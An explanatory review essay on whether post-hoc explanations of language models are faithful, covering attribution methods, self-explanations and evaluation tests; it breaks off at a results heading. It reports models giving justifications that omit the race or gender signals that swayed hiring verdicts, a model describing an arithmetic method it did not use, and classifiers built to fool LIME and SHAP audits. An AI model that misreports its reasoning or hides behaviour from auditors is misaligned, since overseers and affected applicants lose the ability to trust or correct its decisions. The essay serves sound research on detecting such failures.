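# Faithfulness of Post-hoc Explanations for Language Models, and the Case for Grounding Explanations in the Model

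## What it means to explain a language model's output, and what makes an explanation faithful

A language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question, for example, or give a verdict on a job application it is told to screen. An explanation of an output gives the reasons the model produced that text and not some other. People want explanations mostly to decide whether to rely on the output, or to find out whether a decision depended on something it should not have. An explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong about the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model produced its output. It is hard to produce a faithful explanation, and hard to tell whether a given explanation is faithful.

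### How a language model produces an output

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings information from earlier positions into the current one, using weights that it computes for each input. A feed-forward block then transforms the list at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the list instead of overwriting it. The list at one position after one layer is called an activation. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the text in a huge corpus. The numbers in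 the activations come to represent whatever helps with that, and developers do not choose what they stand for.

After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If $h$ is the final activation and $W_y$ is a learned list of numbers belonging to token $y$, the logit is $\ell_y = h \cdot W_y$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

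$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again to get the next one.

Suppose a screening model must answer "Yes" or "No", the two logits are 3 and 1, and every other token is negligible. The probability of "Yes" is then about 88%. If the logit for "Yes" were 1 instead, the probability would be 50%. Explaining why the model recommended an interview therefore means explaining why the logit for "Yes" was higher than the logit for "No". Because the blocks add their outputs together, each logit is a sum with one term per block, leaving aside some rescaling. That sum is exact, but it explains very little by itself, because each term depends on everything the earlier blocks did and nobody can tell what the terms represent by looking at the numbers.

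### Four ways to explain a hiring decision

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told language models to screen job applicants and gave them real résumés, varying only the signs of race or gender, such as the name. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite explicit warnings against discrimination. Suppose one of these models answers "Yes" to an applicant. An explanation of that answer could take four main forms.

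An explanation could be a set of highlighted words. Input attribution gives each word or token a score for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method deletes a word and measures how far the probability of "Yes" falls. Another computes how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the word. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, imagine a résumé with the line "Member of Woman's Chess Club". A high score on "Woman" would be a warning of bias, which the employer could get without collecting data on anyone's gender. Scores for single words can miss how parts of the input work together. For example, a line in the résumé may matter only because it matches a line in the job description. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes methods that score pairs of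 words or phrases for this reason.

The explanation could also be a written reason. The user asks why, and the model replies that the applicant has five years of relevant experience. This is a self-explanation. The model generates it like any other text, one token at a time, from the application and its earlier verdict. The reply has to be a likely continuation, but nothing in the procedure forces it to match the computation that produced the "Yes".

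With a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before giving the verdict, so the written steps can influence the answer, which a reason written afterwards cannot do. But the whole résumé is still in the input, so the name can influence the verdict without appearing in the steps. Asking for reasoning can also change the decision. Karvonen and Marks measured race gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models that gave plain yes-or-no answers and were given a description of Meta as the employer. The gaps vanished when the models reasoned first, then came back when the instructions limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

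Where these gaps appeared, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications, either by keyword search or when another model reviewed them. The same was true for 63 résumés on which one model's decision flipped with the demographic signal. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely, testing seven models with an automated procedure that proposes factors, edits them in and out of the application, and checks whether the model cites them when its decision flips. On hiring, it found unmentioned effects of about 3 to 5 points for gender and race, and in one model for the ability to speak Spanish. Models often did cite the factors, though. Across the paper's three tasks, most of the combinations of model and factor that the procedure did not flag were excluded because the model had openly cited the factor.

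Finally, an explanation could describe the internal computation. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations separately for texts signalling each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space. While the model screened résumés, they shifted every activation to the neutral midpoint along that direction. In the four open models they tried this on, the gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. Such an intervention, a deliberate change made to see how the output responds, supports a claim about what the model was using in its computation, but the claim covers only one influence on the verdict.

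### Explaining a finished model, or building one to be explained

All four are post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a model whose developers did not train it with explanation in mind. A chain of thought counts as post-hoc even though it comes before the answer, because the term refers to how the model was trained. An inherently interpretable model is one whose design or training is supposed to guarantee a certain kind of explanation. The classic examples are small models. In a linear model that adds up points for years of experience and for a degree, the points are the explanation, and in a decision tree, the explanation is the path from the first question to the prediction.

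Madsen and colleagues attribute the split to different beliefs about which models can be explained. People on the inherently interpretable side, notably Cynthia Rudin, think that only models designed for explanation can be. People on the post-hoc side think that opaque models can be explained too, although it may be very hard, and that methods for doing so will apply more widely. The boundary between the two is not sharp. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, is too complex for anyone to follow. And when researchers build an interpretable part into a neural network, the rest of the network usually stays opaque.

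### Plausible and faithful

Most of this debate relies on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of it. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other.

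Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. A judge with no explanation knows that the grounds for the prediction are missing, and a bizarre explanation would raise suspicion, but a convincing false one gives the judge a reason to stop looking for the real grounds.

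Investigators often hope to find the opposite combination, an explanation that is faithful but implausible. Madsen and colleagues cite a study of automated hiring in which applicants for a clerk's job were rejected if they did not mention floor-buffing. A faithful explanation of one of those rejections would have looked absurd and exposed the fault at once, while an explanation based on general suitability would have hidden it.

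Jacovi and Goldberg's basic rule for evaluating explanations is to state whether the test measures faithfulness or how convincing the explanation is. They also reject human judgements of an explanation's quality as evidence of faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so raters report how convincing they find it.

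They exclude human gold labels (reference answers that people supply) on similar grounds. Suppose recruiters underline the words in each résumé that should decide the outcome, and an evaluator scores explanations by their overlap with the underlining. A method that always highlights qualifications will score well, even if the model based its decision on the applicant's name. The problem is worst when the model is wrong, because the human reference then describes reasoning that should have led to a different output. There is some evidence of this tension in practice. Sun compared three kinds of highlights and found that explanations built from pairs of phrases showed a trade-off between one standard measure of faithfulness and agreement with human annotators.

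Jacovi and Goldberg want claims of inherent interpretability to face the same tests as all others, and they had the recent case of attention weights in mind. Many researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation because they show how much each position contributes, but later work cast doubt on this. Madsen and colleagues explain that the network has often mixed information from different words by the time it applies the weights, so a large weight on a position need not mean that the word at that position was important.

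### A heat map that helps and is false

The remaining and least intuitive rule is that one should not infer faithfulness from how well people perform with the help of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for it with an invented system that explains each output with a heat map of the input text, in which stronger colour marks a more important token. The system colours random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect.

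Suppose this system explains the verdicts of a screening model that is right on 80 of 100 applications. A recruiter who always follows the model is right 80 times. A recruiter who notices that some explanations look silly, and reverses the verdict whenever commas are highlighted, is right all 100 times. By the usual standard of such experiments, the explanations are very successful. Yet every heat map presents certain tokens as the cause of the verdict, when the system chose those tokens at random. The recruiter can use the colours to tell whether the model is right, but not to learn why it gave its verdict.

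No real system would be this extreme, and to build one you would already need to know the right answers. The weaker version is more worrying, because if explanations look even slightly better when the model is correct, users will perform better with them whether or not they are faithful. The rule concerns success at the user's own task. Simulatability is a different test, in which people predict what the model will do. The invented system could pass that test too, since anyone who knew the right verdict and saw highlighted commas could infer that the model had given the wrong one.

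These rules exclude some kinds of evidence. On what does count, Jacovi and Goldberg trace the existing tests to three assumptions about how models reason, and they want the results to be degrees of faithfulness instead of a pass or a fail.

### Why fluent text makes the problem worse

A language model's bad explanations usually read as well as its good ones, because training rewards coherent and helpful text whatever its subject. This makes them harder to spot than bad heat maps, which may look wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's self-explanations persuasive even when its prediction was incorrect. Technical vocabulary in a flawed medical explanation may also persuade a layperson, while a doctor would spot the flaw.

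A language model can explain its answer by describing a correct method that it did not use. The AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one path in the network computes a rough size for the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing them. The model's description is clear and gives a correct method of addition, so a reader could not tell from the text alone that the model had reached the answer differently.

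Written reasons are also harder to check. If a heat map marks "Woman" as important, an evaluator can delete the word and see whether the output changes, but if the stated reason is that the applicant lacks leadership, there is no word to delete. Lipton noted that people already use such reasons in hiring and college admissions, where talk of leadership or originality often disguises racial or gender discrimination, and warned against building machines that do the same at scale. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) sensibly argues that a good rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, but that identifying the source of a decision takes further evidence. Mistaking one for the other can harm people who act on the stated reason. An applicant who is told that experience was the problem may spend two years getting more of it, then be rejected again for whatever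 the model was actually responding to.

Researchers disagree about where faithful explanations of language models should come from. Some hold that scores for the input words, computed after training, are usable if the methods have been properly tested. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends the model's own explanations because they help an observer predict its behaviour. Researchers who study mechanism, including those at Anthropic, think that talking to a model can reveal only so much and that one has to look at the computation itself. Another group wants to train models to describe their own internals, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) pursues the same aim differently, by training one copy of a model to put activations into words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from those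 words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues prefer to build concepts that people can understand into the model while it trains, rather than explain a finished model.

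## The view that input attributions computed after training are usable, and the tests they have faced

Most organisations that need explanations already have a model, usually one that someone else built. Madsen and colleagues report that companies, including insurers and lenders, adopt off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and consider explanation afterwards. Input attribution suits them because it works on an existing model without retraining, so the model loses no capability. They can also use the same method on later models. Some methods require only the ability to send in text and read the probability of the answer, without access to the network's internals.

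Anyone can also check the scores by deleting a word and running the model again. Some methods satisfy axioms, which are conditions their inventors set in advance for a sensible score. The most important one here is completeness, which requires the words' scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information.

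Many practitioners find this view convincing. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% reported using attribution. Across all methods, 44.1% said explanations had helped significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people with good experiences may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found enthusiasm among users who had misunderstood the tools.

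### How the methods arrive at a score

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that the model looks up for it, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every token. To get one score per token, the user either takes the size of its gradient or multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, which is called "input times gradient". Both scores describe only how the model responds to tiny changes. When the model already gives its answer a probability near 1, tiny changes barely affect the output, so the gradient can be close to zero even for the word that made the probability so high.

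Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The user picks a baseline text, often a row of padding tokens that carry no content, and moves in small steps from its embeddings to those of the real text. At each step the program computes the gradient. It then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. If $E$ holds the embeddings of the real text, $E'$ those of the baseline, and $f$ is the logit of the answer, the score of token $i$ is

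$$\phi_i = (e_i - e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(E' + t\,(E-E')\big)\,dt$$

The method is complete for the same reason that adding up the slope along a path gives the total height climbed. Its drawback is that the intermediate points are blends of padding and words, which don't correspond to any text the model has processed.

LIME, from 2016, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which words are present, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

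Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and noting how much the output changes when a given word arrives. The word's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present, then

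$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Shapley values are complete too, but they take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, since a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets. SHAP, introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values from a sample of those subsets.

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already produces them. An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every earlier position a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The user has to choose one head or average over several, and then reads the weights as importance scores.

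### Six answers to "not bad"

These methods can give very different results without any of them being wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose a model scores the sentiment of film reviews, with positive numbers for praise. It scores an empty text 0, "not" alone −1, "bad" alone −2, and "not bad" +2.

Removing one word at a time gives "not" a score of 4, because the rating falls from 2 to −2 without it, and gives "bad" a score of 3. Showing the model each word by itself gives −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad". The Shapley value averages a word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "not" comes first, it changes the rating by −1, and "bad" then adds 3. If "bad" comes first, it changes the rating by −2, and "not" then adds 4. The averages are 1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad", which add up to the full rating of 2.

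LIME's scores depend on how it weights copies by their closeness to the original. If every missing word halves a copy's weight, the best linear fit gives scores of 2.33 and 1.33. Equal weights for all four texts give 1.5 and 0.5, and as the weights concentrate on the nearest copies, the scores approach 4 and 3. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize LIME for leaving the choice of weights to the user without saying what aspect of the explanation it controls.

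Computing gradients requires inputs that vary continuously, so let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of "not" and "bad" is present. The formula $-a - 2b + 5ab$ reproduces all four ratings. At the full text, its gradient is 4 for "not" and 3 for "bad". As $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for "not" rises from −1 to 4 and the gradient for "bad" from −2 to 3. Integrated gradients averages these values, giving 1.5 and 0.5, which match the Shapley values. A real network would respond differently to partly present words, and the match would usually disappear.

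| Method | Question that the scores answer | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | How does the model rate this word by itself? | −1 | −2 |
| Removing one word | How far would the rating fall without this word? | 4 | 3 |
| Gradient | How would the rating respond to slightly more of this word? | 4 | 3 |
| LIME, halving weights | Which linear rule best imitates the model near this text? | 2.33 | 1.33 |
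| Shapley values | What is this word's share, averaged over all orders? | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | What did this word add as the whole text faded in? | 1.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers are all correct, but a reader who sees +0.5 next to "bad" may conclude that the model treats the word as mild praise, even though "bad" by itself gets the lowest rating of the four inputs. The combination drives the rating, adding 5 points beyond the separate effects of the two words, and no list with one number per word can show that. Attention weights would be even less informative. A head might put 0.7 on "bad" and 0.3 on "not", but these shares of attention have no sign and no connection to the rating's scale.

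### Removing the highlighted words, and keeping only them

The usual way to test a set of highlighted words is to see what happens to the output without them and with nothing else. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the model's answer when the highlighted words are gone. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. Suppose the screening model says "Yes" with probability 0.88. Without the five highlighted words the probability is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.48. With only those five words it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.08. A good highlight has a large comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency. (Some papers report how much of the answer survives instead of how much it falls, which reverses both directions.)

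An evaluator needs to measure how the model's score changes both when the highlighted words are removed and when only those words are kept. In "not bad", highlighting only "bad" does very well on the first test, because removing it lowers the score by 3 points. It fails the second, because keeping only "bad" changes the rating from positive to the lowest possible.

Both measurements feed the model damaged text. If the probability of "Yes" falls sharply after a deletion, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may handle damaged résumés badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for faithful scores. The scores must predict how changes to the input affect the output, and the changed inputs must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. By this standard, gradient methods fail the first condition, because the response to tiny changes does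 not predict the effect of deleting a word, and deletion methods fail the second. The paper's remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words, which gives up the main attraction of post-hoc methods, that they can explain a finished model without changing its training.

### Randomised weights and retrained networks

Researchers developed the classic tests of attribution on image classifiers, years before the current language models. For an image, each pixel gets a score, and the scores form a picture called a saliency map.

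Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses everything it has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and input times gradient fell in between. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in a test photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

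A second test compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise their examples, with maps from properly trained networks. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The maps from the failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model. This is partly because some methods multiply the gradient by the input, and the product keeps the input's outline even when the gradient is noise. Readers can make the same mistake with heat maps over text, because content words look like the right ones to highlight whatever the model did with them.

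*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged this test, finding that its outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both marked the relevant object and produced maps visibly different from those of a random network, so both passed. If an image contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it, so a method can fail the original check partly because of the images used.

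Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed the problem of damaged inputs with a test called remove and retrain. For each method, the test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. If the deleted pixels carried information needed for the task, accuracy should fall even though the new network was trained on images with gaps. They applied the test to 18 methods on three image collections, deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each condition.

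In the control condition, which deleted a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unlike those the network was trained on, rather than from lost information. When measured with retraining, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and mostly did worse. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute scores for many noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squared scores and the other takes the variance of the scores.

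Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that, after retraining, the network under test is no longer the one whose decisions the scores were meant to explain. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in the test. Processing an attribution map without looking at the model or the data cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved a method's result. They traced this to a bias in favour of blurry maps. The lesson about damaged inputs carries over to text, but none of these percentages do, because neighbouring pixels repeat each other much more than neighbouring words.

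### The dispute over attention

Language researchers disagreed over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single layer of attention on top. They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) sums up the result as no consistent correlation, although gradients and leaving words out agreed fairly well with each other. Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction nearly the same. They often found such weights. They argued that if two very different heat maps accompany the same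 prediction, it is hard to call either one the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second experiment. A network computes its attention weights with the same parameters that process the text, but Jain and Wallace set each weight by hand, so their alternative weights might be ones that no trained network would produce. A fairer test is to train a new network to make the same predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this for text classification and could still obtain different weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the procedure on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and did not obtain different weights. Attention therefore seems freer to vary in some tasks than in others, and results from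 classification can't be assumed to hold for other tasks. The objection does not affect Jain and Wallace's first finding, which is the one that matters to a user who wants attention weights to predict what deleting a word would do.

### A model built to deceive, and methods that disagree

LIME and the usual forms of SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, which someone can exploit to hide the model's real behaviour. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that detect whether a record is real or altered, then discriminate on real records and apply a harmless rule to altered ones. Because the explanation method mostly tests the classifier on altered records, its explanations mostly describe the harmless rule. One demonstration used data on defendants from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Slack and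 colleagues counted how often each feature ranked in the top three in the explanations, and found that the attack could push race below the rank it should have had. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

A résumé with half its words missing would be even easier to detect than an altered court record. The experiment matters even to an employer who only wants to understand a model that nobody has rigged, because it shows that LIME explains the model's behaviour on altered texts, which can differ from its behaviour on real ones even when nobody intends it to.

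Even with honest models, different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in 2022. Madsen and colleagues regard these conflicts as hard to reconcile, given that the inventors of each method present it as faithful. The "not bad" example suggests that some conflicts are harmless, because the methods answer different questions. But a user with two conflicting heat maps rarely knows whether that is the reason or whether one map is bad, and few users choose a method for the question it answers. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the 24 mentions of attribution were spread over 16 techniques. Ease of implementation or good documentation guided the choice for 52.9% of respondents, and rigorous research backing did so for 29.4%. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

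### The impossibility theorem

The most general objection is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, journal version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether a user can tell from attributions how a model would respond to a changed input. Recourse depends on this, because a rejected applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering some quantity would help. So does checking whether the model is sensitive to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

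The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model just adds up separate contributions from each input feature, each feature gets the score it would get if it were the only one.

For example, a model might score applicants only by years of experience, giving 0 at the baseline of zero years and 2 at five years. Completeness then forces the attribution for an applicant with five years to be 2. If the score rises steadily with experience, a sixth year would help. If the score climbs to 4 at three years and then falls because the model penalises overqualified people, a sixth year would hurt. The attribution is the same in both cases because it equals the total change in score from the baseline. The applicant can't use it to learn whether another year would help, since that depends on the slope at five years.

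Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. They assume that the feature can vary continuously around the example, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear shapes outside it, which ordinary neural networks satisfy. Then for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class has exactly that behaviour and receives exactly that number as its attribution. A user who looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, therefore faces the limit

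$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability, across all rising models, that the user correctly identifies the model as rising. Sensitivity is the same measure for falling models. A rule with 70% specificity can have at most 30% sensitivity, which tossing a weighted coin would also achieve.

This claim concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attributions are more reliable on real models. They prove that, for a family of simple polynomial models drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested both practical tasks. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes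 did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the image datasets.

The theorem does not rule out every use of input attributions. Plain gradients are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they succeed for questions about small enough changes. The effect of removing one word is not complete either, as the scores of 4 and 3 for a rating of 2 show. The proof assumes features that take more than a few values, so it does not directly apply to a word that is either in the text or out of it. The theorem also concerns questions about changed inputs, so Shapley values can still be used to divide up the total output by someone who understands that they do only that.

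The paper's remedy is to change the input and observe the output. This can take many queries. By the paper's calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough for a 90% chance of detecting whether a model reacts to small changes in any combination of ten features. But an employer needs only one run to learn what happens to one application without the word "Woman". A modest use of attribution is therefore easy to defend, in which the scores provide a shortlist of features that may matter and direct changes to the input show which ones do. Madsen and colleagues likewise see a place for these explanations in drug discovery, where researchers test the resulting hypotheses by physical experiment.

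The same caution applies to the critical results. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that the faithfulness of importance scores depends on the task and the model. A defender can conclude that a method's failure on photographs does not show that it will fail on résumés, and that each user should test the method on the model in question. Madsen and colleagues count this dependence against the whole approach, because its methods were supposed to work everywhere and because, without guarantees, nobody can recognise a faithful method. Both conclusions fit the evidence, but the defender's requires testing that people seldom do. In the survey, 44.1% of practitioners said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

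### Tests on current language models

Removal tests are harder to interpret for generated text. Removing the decisive word from a classifier's input may change its answer, but a language model may still produce someone's birthplace after the sentence stating it is removed, because it learned the fact in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports this problem in tracing generated biographies to sentences in a source. Removing the right sentence did not reliably remove the content, because the model could write plausible text from memory. Word overlap between source and output also gave methods that simply match words an advantage on one of the paper's measures.

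A flaw in some popular scores comes from how much text they leave in place. Certain tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that hands out scores around 0.8 then keeps about 80% of the text, while one that hands out scores around 0.2 keeps 20%, and the first looks more sufficient because the model has more to read. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. Good results can also hide a narrow explanation. On a hate speech dataset, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the words chosen by integrated gradients cut accuracy sharply, but the method had fixed on a few explicitly toxic words and missed words whose meaning depended on context. (The paper proposes a competing method.)

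When a model reasons before it answers, its final answer may depend mostly on the line just above it, which in turn depends on the question. A method that scores only the prompt's influence on the final token misses these intermediate links. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces them back step by step through the generated text. Adding this tracing to five existing attribution methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B improved the result in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. This is strong evidence that the older methods leave something out, though the comparisons used removal tests, which have all the difficulties described above.

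Evaluators can avoid those difficulties if they know in advance where an answer came from. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving models passages that contradict what they learned in training. For example, a model that would normally place the football club Newport County in Newport is given a passage saying that the club has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara" rather than "Newport", the answer came from the passage, and a good highlight should point there. The study tested four highlighting methods on four datasets and five models, from GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The methods were integrated gradients, attention weights from one influential head, replacing each token with padding, and a new method that chooses its attention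 head by analysing the network's internals.

The first task was to tell from the five highest scores whether the model had used the passage or its memory. Replacing tokens removed about 20% of the uncertainty in a typical case, though this varied widely between models and datasets. The new method removed about 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention each removed about 9%. Integrated gradients and attention had both done well on the paper's conventional tests of faithfulness, so a user who relied on those tests would have chosen a poor method for this task.

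Integrated gradients was much better at the narrower task of finding the answer word in the passage when the model had copied it. It typically ranked the word around third, almost as high as the new method did, while the token-replacement method ranked it between fifth and sixth. A method can evidently be good at locating "Ankara" but poor at showing whether the model relied on it. When Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset, they found high scores on punctuation and words like "The", on names near the answer, and on the question itself.

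All four methods got worse as the passages got longer. When the input contained two passages, integrated gradients and token replacement also tended to favour the later one, and the two attention-based methods the earlier one, regardless of content. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias. Sun and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the methods or reflects a real preference in the models. The models they tested are small by the standards of 2026 and give answers of a word or a short phrase, so larger models that follow instructions may behave differently. But screening an applicant also involves two long documents, a job description and a résumé. If the résumé comes second, integrated gradients may highlight it partly because of its position. An employer can check this by reversing the order and computing the scores again.

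## The view that a model's own written explanations are informative

A sentence can express things that a list of scores cannot. If a model writes that an employee will probably quit because she has only just joined, the reader learns which factor the model cites and how it affects the prediction, and can infer that the same employee with five years' service might get a different answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues use inferences of this kind to defend self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where they hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They accept that self-explanations are often wrong, but argue that these explanations still contain information about the model's criteria that an observer would not otherwise have. Obtaining a self-explanation also requires no access to the network, and the reader can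 ask follow-up questions.

### Predicting the answer to a nearby case

The idea builds on counterfactual simulatability, which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed as a test of written explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they cannot, the explanation gave the reader a false idea of how the model handles such questions. The paper measured how often readers' predictions matched the model's answers, which it called precision. Precision was low, and it did not correlate with how convincing people found the explanations.

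Precision can also make an explanation look more informative than it is. Someone who knows that penguins cannot fly may predict the model's answer correctly without reading any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much more accurate predictions are with the explanation than without it.

The model under evaluation, called the reference model, reads a description of (for example) a patient. It answers whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then take a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two of the listed features, such as age and cholesterol. Another language model, the predictor, is given both descriptions and the reference model's answer for the first patient. It guesses the reference model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers check both guesses against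 the reference model's actual answer.

Mayne and colleagues use real cases because invented ones can be absurd. When they tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They also keep the cases similar to one another, because a question about a very different case would mostly test something other than the explanation. For example, a reader can't tell from a model's explanation that a hummingbird outweighs a pea what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

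The score is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, then

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is also 9 points, but it removes 90% of the errors. An NSG of 1 means the predictor made no mistakes with the explanation, and a negative value means the explanation made the predictor's guesses worse.

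### Results for 18 models

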